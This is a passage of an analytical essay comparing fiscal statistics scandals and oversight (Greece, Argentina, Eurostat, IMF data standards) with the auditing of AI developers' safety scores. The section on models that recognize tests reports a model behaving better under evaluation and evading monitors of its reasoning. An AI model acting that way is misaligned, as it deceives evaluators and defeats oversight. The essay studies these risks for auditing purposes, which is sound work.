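The interest payments show why a shared definition was not enough. Nobody disputed what counted as interest, and finance ministry officials had calculated the correct adjustment, €495 million, by March 2009. The ministry's accounting office nevertheless entered €45 million in the tables it supplied for Eurostat.

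Hospital debts were distorted in both directions. The statistical office's survey showed about €3.3 billion in unpaid bills for 2005 to 2008, but the office recorded only €2.3 billion. When Eurostat asked about these debts in April, it received official documents in which the health ministry certified the lower amounts. In October, the finance ministry told the statistical office to add another €2.5 billion to the 2008 deficit. The office objected, and the ministry had no evidence that the whole amount belonged in 2008. A new government may benefit from a large deficit in its predecessor's last full year, so even a revision that makes a figure worse can be self-serving.

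### What Eurostat could not check

Eurostat's quality checks relied on countries to cooperate in good faith. Its staff could ask Greek statisticians how they estimated hospital spending, but had almost no power over the hospitals' and ministries' own accounts. After the 2004 revisions, the European Commission asked for something close to audit powers. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, granted only part of the request. In its *Excessive deficit procedure* resolution, the European Parliament later criticized the Council for failing to act on Eurostat's 2004 warning.

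The Council gave Eurostat stronger powers in July 2010. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) No 679/2010* (2010), Eurostat visits every member state regularly to discuss its figures. If it finds significant risks, it can make a more thorough "methodological visit" and examine the accounts of any government body, including social security funds and local authorities. The regulation lists five warning signs that could justify such a visit. Four of them would also be useful to someone overseeing AI developers, and the fifth has a looser equivalent:

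| Warning sign in the regulation | Possible equivalent for AI safety metrics |
|---|---|
| Frequent, large revisions without a clear explanation | Published scores change between editions of a model report |
| Late or missing answers to Eurostat's questions | The developer won't disclose the number of attempts |
| An unexplained change of method that affects the result | A new judge, with no results from the old one for comparison |
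| Disputes over method that remain open for two reports in a row | An evaluator's objection that the developer ignores in its next report |
| Debt that persistently grows by more or less than the deficit explains | Low attack success rates alongside many successful attacks in real use |

The last sign is debt that keeps rising faster than the reported deficit can explain. A government that runs a deficit of €10 billion should see its debt rise by roughly the same amount. If the debt rises by €18 billion year after year, the reported deficit may leave out some spending. AI safety has no such accounting identity, but a large gap between a developer's scores and those on an independent leaderboard would also be a reason to look closer.

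Eurostat used the new powers in Greece almost immediately. In early 2010, a Council decision published on EUR-Lex had put the 2009 deficit at 12¾% of GDP, based on data that Eurostat had not validated. In November, after several visits, Eurostat published a figure of 15.4% and withdrew its warning about Greek data. According to Agence Europe's *First “reliable” Greek statistics in five years* (2010), a Commission spokesperson said this was the first time in at least five years that Greek figures had appeared without caveats. In *On the quality of fiscal data reported by Member States in 2010* (2011), the European Commission also judged the figures sufficiently reliable. But Greece also had a new government and was borrowing from the EU and the IMF on strict conditions, so the audit powers may explain only part of the improvement.

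The EU later added fines. In March 2012, Spain sent Eurostat incorrect deficit figures because the region of Valencia had left out some of its health spending. *Council Decision (EU) 2015/1289* (2015) attributes this to serious negligence by the region's audit office, which should have caught the omission. Spain had to revise its reported expenditure by €1.893 billion. The regulation sets the starting point for a fine at 5% of the misreported amount, which was €94.65 million, but the Council of the European Union (2015) settled on 1%, or €18.93 million, more than three years after Spain had sent the figures. It was the first fine of its kind. A penalty this small and slow probably deters a government less than the prospect of inspectors who can examine its accounts.

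### Argentina and the IMF

In Argentina, the disputed figures were GDP and the consumer price index for Greater Buenos Aires. Critics thought the official inflation rate was far too low. A low rate made the government's economic record look better and reduced its payments on bonds linked to the index.

The IMF requires its members to provide accurate data. The IMF (2011) welcomed Argentina's promise to work with IMF staff on the accuracy of its data. Seven months later, the IMF (2012) regretted that Argentina's price index was no closer to international guidelines. On February 1, 2013, the IMF (2013) censured Argentina, the first country to be censured this way, and gave it until September 29 to correct its inflation and GDP figures. The Bretton Woods Project's *Fund censures Argentina over inflation figures* (2013) notes that if Argentina failed to comply, the IMF could consider declaring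 it ineligible for IMF resources and suspending its voting rights.

Argentina missed the deadline. In December, the IMF (2013) noted that the country had not adopted the measures but was preparing a new price index. Instead of imposing tougher sanctions, the IMF set a new timetable. According to Public Finance Focus' *Argentina's deadline to improve economic data extended by IMF*, Argentina had to publish a new national price index and revised GDP estimates by the end of March 2014, and complete further steps by February 2015. The IMF did not lift the censure until November 2016.

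Argentina's economy minister called the censure a "double standard", according to the Bangkok Post's *Argentina to launch new inflation data method*, and the ministry pointed out that many countries had changed how they measured prices and unemployment. This was a reasonable point about changes of method in general, but a country that replaces its index for good reasons can calculate both versions for the same months and publish the difference, as statisticians do in double-coding. Argentina's government had instead fined statisticians who published figures that contradicted its own, according to Business Insider's *The IMF Has Put Argentina On The Road To The Worst Punishment*.

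The two cases also show how much the form of oversight matters. Eurostat eventually gained the right to inspect Greek accounts, and could then help produce a better number. The IMF could judge Argentina's figures and threaten the country's membership, but Argentina had to produce better figures itself. More than five years passed between the IMF's first statement and the end of the censure, and an AI developer might release a dozen models in that time.

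### How common misreporting is

The scandals in Greece and Argentina show how harmonization can fail, but they are poor evidence of how often it does. People wrote long reports about them because the errors were large and had serious consequences. The IMF Independent Evaluation Office suspects that wrong or incomplete data are quite common, but that most cases have little consequence and go unreported.

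The results of routine EU checks are more reassuring. In October 2010, 18 countries sent Eurostat a total of 29 corrected reports. Apart from the Greek revisions, most fixed minor errors and inconsistencies, and Eurostat placed no warning on any other country's figures that year. But we can't use these results to estimate how many countries report honestly, because Eurostat had also approved the Greek figures in April 2009, and the European Commission later conceded that even its intensive monitoring had not revealed the full extent of the interference.

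The same problem applies to AI. If auditors examined only the few developers that people already distrusted and found misreporting at most of them, this wouldn't show that most developers misreport. To estimate how common misreporting is, auditors would need to choose developers or test results at random and have the same access to records in every case.

### Whether voluntary standards pay

Regulators would need fewer inspectors if honest reporting brought a clear reward. The IMF has tested this idea with its Special Data Dissemination Standard (SDDS), launched in 1996 after a financial crisis in Mexico. Subscribing countries agree to publish key economic data on a national website. A looser standard, the General Data Dissemination System (GDDS), followed for countries with less statistical capacity. *Transparency Pays* (Choi and Medina Cas, 2017) explains that countries also publish calendars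 of release dates in advance, which gives investors more certainty.

Several studies have tested whether subscribers pay less to borrow. They measure the spread, the extra interest a government pays compared with the US government.

| Study | What it measured | Estimated effect of joining |
|---|---|---|
| Cady, 2004 draft | SDDS, new bonds | 0.75 points lower |
| Cady, 2005 | SDDS, new bonds | 20% lower, or 0.55 points |
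| Cady and Pellechio, 2006 | SDDS, new bonds | 20% lower, or 0.5 points |
| Cady and Pellechio, 2006 | GDDS, new bonds | 8% lower, or 0.2 points |
| Choi and Hashimoto, 2017 | Either standard, bonds already on the market | 15% lower after a year, or 0.75 points |
| De Resende and Loyola, 2015 version | Either standard, access to financial markets | No significant benefit |

The first estimates come from *Does SDDS Subscription Reduce Borrowing Costs for Emerging Market Economies?* (Cady 2004; published version 2005). *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives* (Cady and Pellechio 2006) extended the work to 26 countries and both IMF data standards. A cut of half a percentage point in the interest rate on a $1 billion bond would save a government $5 million a year.

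The main difficulty is self-selection, because countries choose whether and when to join. A finance minister who plans to cut the deficit and control inflation may also sign up to a data standard. If borrowing costs then fall, investors may be responding to the minister's other policies. De Resende and Loyola (2016) reexamined the question for the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office in *On the Effect of IMF Data Standards Initiatives*. In an earlier version of the study, they criticized Cady's work for assuming that a country's decision to join was unrelated to its economic condition.

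Choi and Hashimoto (2017), in *The Effects of Data Transparency Policy Reforms*, tried to address this objection. They compared each country's spread before and after it joined, usually within four quarters either way, for up to 26 countries. They found no unusual changes in growth, debt, inflation or three other economic measures before countries joined. When they repeated the analysis with false joining dates, the effect disappeared. Dropping Nigeria, whose spread had fallen from about 17 points to 8, made little difference.

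These checks make coincidence less likely, but they don't rule out self-selection. Investors can learn about a government's plans before those plans affect growth or debt. Inflation also fell significantly after countries joined, which suggests other policies may have been changing too. Five of the countries, including Argentina and Mexico, subscribed in the same quarter of 1996 as part of a collective response to the Mexican crisis, so a general recovery could explain part of the later fall in their spreads.

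Choi and Hashimoto partly addressed this last problem by using the dates on which countries met the SDDS's requirements, which varied more. Spreads still fell, but by less than after subscription. If the estimates are right, investors rewarded subscribing more than meeting the requirements. This is risky because the SDDS covers what countries publish and when, but does not prevent them from publishing wrong numbers. Argentina, for example, had belonged to the SDDS for more than 16 years when the IMF censured it.

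The researchers' employers also affect how much weight their findings deserve. Choi and Hashimoto worked in the IMF division responsible for the standards when they did their study, and the IMF also published Cady's papers. The skeptical study came from the IMF's independent evaluators. The evidence is therefore compatible with a modest benefit but too weak to show that rewards from investors can replace checks on the data. Customers and insurers might likewise reward an AI developer for joining a reporting scheme before anyone has verified the developer's scores.

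### Four nations with different priorities

Figures can fail to be comparable even when nobody has anything to hide. England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run many of their own public services, and their statisticians mainly serve local needs. The Office for Statistics Regulation's *The adequacy of UK-wide comparable statistics and data* (2025) found that statisticians had put more effort into explaining the differences between the four nations' figures than into producing comparable ones.

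Each UK nation has its own method for measuring fuel poverty, the number of households that struggle to afford heating. Statisticians have carefully documented how the four methods differ, but the results still aren't comparable, and nobody can add them up to get a figure for the whole UK. Jailbreak test results can also be impossible to compare, even when the tests are fully documented.

The Office for Statistics Regulation attributes much of the problem to weak incentives. When money is short, statistical offices prioritize local needs and whoever pays for the statistics. The four nations' agreement, the Concordat on Statistics, commits them to work together but not to publish comparable figures on any particular subject. Offices also differ in their legal access to data. Northern Ireland's statistical agency told the regulator that it had no legal framework for obtaining linked records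 from government departments there.

The four UK nations did better in two cases. Their official homelessness figures are not comparable because each nation follows its own housing law, but statisticians established that the numbers of homeless households in temporary accommodation can be compared. When the UK began a program to house Ukrainian refugees, the four nations paused to agree on what to record before collecting any data.

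AI developers could follow both examples. They could agree on a narrow measure, such as the success rate of single attempts at goals that every company forbids, and settle the method for each new type of test before they run it. The regulator recommends that the four nations choose priority topics, score how comparable the current figures are, and publish the scores.

### Selective reporting

EU governments must complete the same tables every April and October, whatever the results. AI developers have much more freedom to choose which tests to run and which results to publish, so they can mislead readers even if every number they report is correct.

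Heron 2, a model from the invented company Northlight, had an attack success rate of 8% on 200 harmful goals. Suppose Northlight tests it on five equally difficult sets of 200 goals, and the true rate on each is 8%. The measured rates will vary by chance, with a standard error of about 1.9 percentage points. If Northlight publishes only the lowest of the five, it will report about 6% on average. With twenty sets, the lowest would usually be between 4% and 5%. An auditor who checked only the published result would find every attempt correctly counted and would not detect the selection.

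One possible remedy is to commit to publication in advance, as countries do with the IMF's release calendars. A country that announces on January 1 that it will publish its inflation figure on March 15 can't easily delay a bad one. A developer could similarly register its tests before running them, including the goals, judge and number of attempts, and commit to publishing all the results. Someone would still need to confirm that there were no unregistered runs.

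### Models that recognize tests

A further problem for AI evaluation is that a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. National accounts have no close parallel, since a Greek hospital's unpaid bills stay the same whether or not Eurostat is visiting. According to Mowshowitz's review of OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model showed more signs of recognizing when it was under evaluation and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

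Signs of recognition don't prove that a model's scores are wrong, since a model might notice a test and act as usual. But if it behaves better when it notices, its score will look too good. Let r be the rate at which attacks succeed in normal use, and q the share of test prompts that the model recognizes. If it never complies with a harmful request in a prompt it recognizes, and recognition is unrelated to how well an attack works, the measured rate is

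measured rate = (1 − q) × r.

Two models with different values of q can then appear in the wrong order:

| Model | Rate in normal use | Test prompts recognized | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 70% | 3% |
| B | 5% | 20% | 4% |

Model A is twice as easy to attack as model B but gets the better score. This error could occur even if both developers were honest, and neither a shared definition nor a common test would remove it. Correcting for the judge's mistakes wouldn't help either, because the judge is right that the responses are safe.

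Testers would need to estimate q for each model, which is hard because a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. Testers could make test prompts look more like ordinary use, or compare test results with a sample of real conversations. The second approach resembles Eurostat's comparison of deficits with debts, because both check a reported figure against something that the reporting process doesn't control. But usually only the developer has those conversations, and they are private.

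### Who can require or check disclosure

Three arrangements now give outsiders some power over developers' safety claims:

| | EU code of practice and AI Act | California's SB 53 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | A voluntary code that supports a binding law | Binding law | Voluntary commitments |
| What companies must do | Report their tests and safeguards to the EU's AI Office | Publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk | Form safety teams and hire outside auditors |
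| Who can check | The European Commission and independent evaluators | The state's attorney general, who can sue | Auditors hired by the companies |
| Does it define the metrics? | No | No | No |

The EU has the strongest powers of the three. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information. These powers are closer to those Eurostat had after 2010 than to those it had before. But the code lets developers decide what counts as a successful attack and how many attempts to make.

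Most duties under California's SB 53, adopted in September 2025, apply to large developers of the most advanced models. These companies must publicly summarize the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about these risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company that reported Northlight's 8% as 6% because it miscounted might break the law, but one that got 6% by choosing an easier definition and disclosed that choice probably would not.

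Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed under the White House accord to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to keep its records accurate. In Greece, officials exchanged some figures by telephone without written documentation, and nobody could tell who was responsible for them. The European Commission recommended that agencies certify and sign for the figures they supply. The accord's standards could include a similar rule for AI developers, which would make it harder to change a score on its way from the testing team to the model report.

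Auditors still need a common standard to check scores against. If Northlight counts only complete, working instructions as success and a rival also counts partial ones, auditors can confirm that each company followed its own method, but readers can't compare the two scores. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient. Eurostat, by contrast, doesn't rely on fees from the countries it inspects.

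### How outsiders check confidential records

Developers have good reasons to keep harmful prompts, successful responses and test questions secret. Statistical offices must also protect the people and companies in their records, but they have found ways to let outsiders work with those records.

Britain's Office for National Statistics lets researchers analyse confidential records through its Secure Research Service. A researcher needs accreditation, which includes training and a promise to protect the data, and separate approval for the project. Staff remove names and addresses from the records. The researcher works inside a secure system and can't download the data. Before any results leave the system, staff check that they don't reveal anything about a particular person or firm, as a table might if one of its cells covered only two firms. Other accredited researchers can apply to use the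 same data and repeat the analysis.

Member states can lend Eurostat experts in national accounting for its methodological visits. Statistics Netherlands, for example, joined the visit to Athens in November 2009. Such experts know from their own work where errors are likely to go unnoticed. They must sign a confidentiality commitment before they see confidential records, and Eurostat may use those records only to assess the quality of the data.

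Government institutes and independent evaluators are a better choice than rival developers for inspecting an AI developer's internal records. Rivals have the right expertise, as Anthropic and OpenAI showed when they tested each other's models. But they compete much more directly than Greece and the Netherlands do, and an engineer who has seen a rival's training methods can't forget them.

For dangerous test details, the STREAM checklist recommends attestation, a published statement from an independent third party. How much this is worth depends on what the outsider saw and was free to say. The health ministry's documents on Greek hospital debts were also a kind of attestation, but the ministry belonged to the government whose figures were in question. A useful statement about Heron 2 would come from someone independent of Northlight and confirm that:

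- the evaluator had seen a log of every test run on the model, including unpublished ones
- the model and safeguards in the test matched those in the released version
- 16 of the 200 goals met the published definition of success
- people had checked a random sample of the judge's verdicts, with the error rates given
- the prompts were really harmful.

None of this would reveal a prompt or a response. If the same evaluator inspected several developers' tests, it could also say whether their definitions and goals were similar enough for a comparison.

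Confidential access lets outside reviewers use a developer's internal data, but they may be unable to publish their most informative evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, November 2026) used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how quickly the company's models were improving. It concluded that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

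The access was still valuable because it let METR reach a conclusion that outsiders could not have reached from public information. In a separate review, METR said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that publicly contradicts the company it reviews is more credible than one that only confirms the company's claims. But readers have to trust METR's judgment on the central question because they can't see the evidence behind it.

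Like Anthropic, the data's owner in Britain's secure service controls what leaves the system, but the service's rules protect individuals and firms, and other approved researchers can repeat the work. Anthropic removed evidence on commercial and strategic grounds, and a second evaluator would need the company's permission to check METR's estimate. Giving more than one accredited evaluator a right of access would reduce this dependence on a single reviewer.

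Rules on redaction would help too. Under SB 53, companies may redact required documents to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, among other things. They must describe the nature of each redaction and justify it as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. An evaluator could also state whether its conclusion would change without the redacted evidence. For a safety metric, the definition, the number of attempts, the active safeguards and the judge's error rates should rarely need redacting, because they reveal little that would help an attacker or a competitor.
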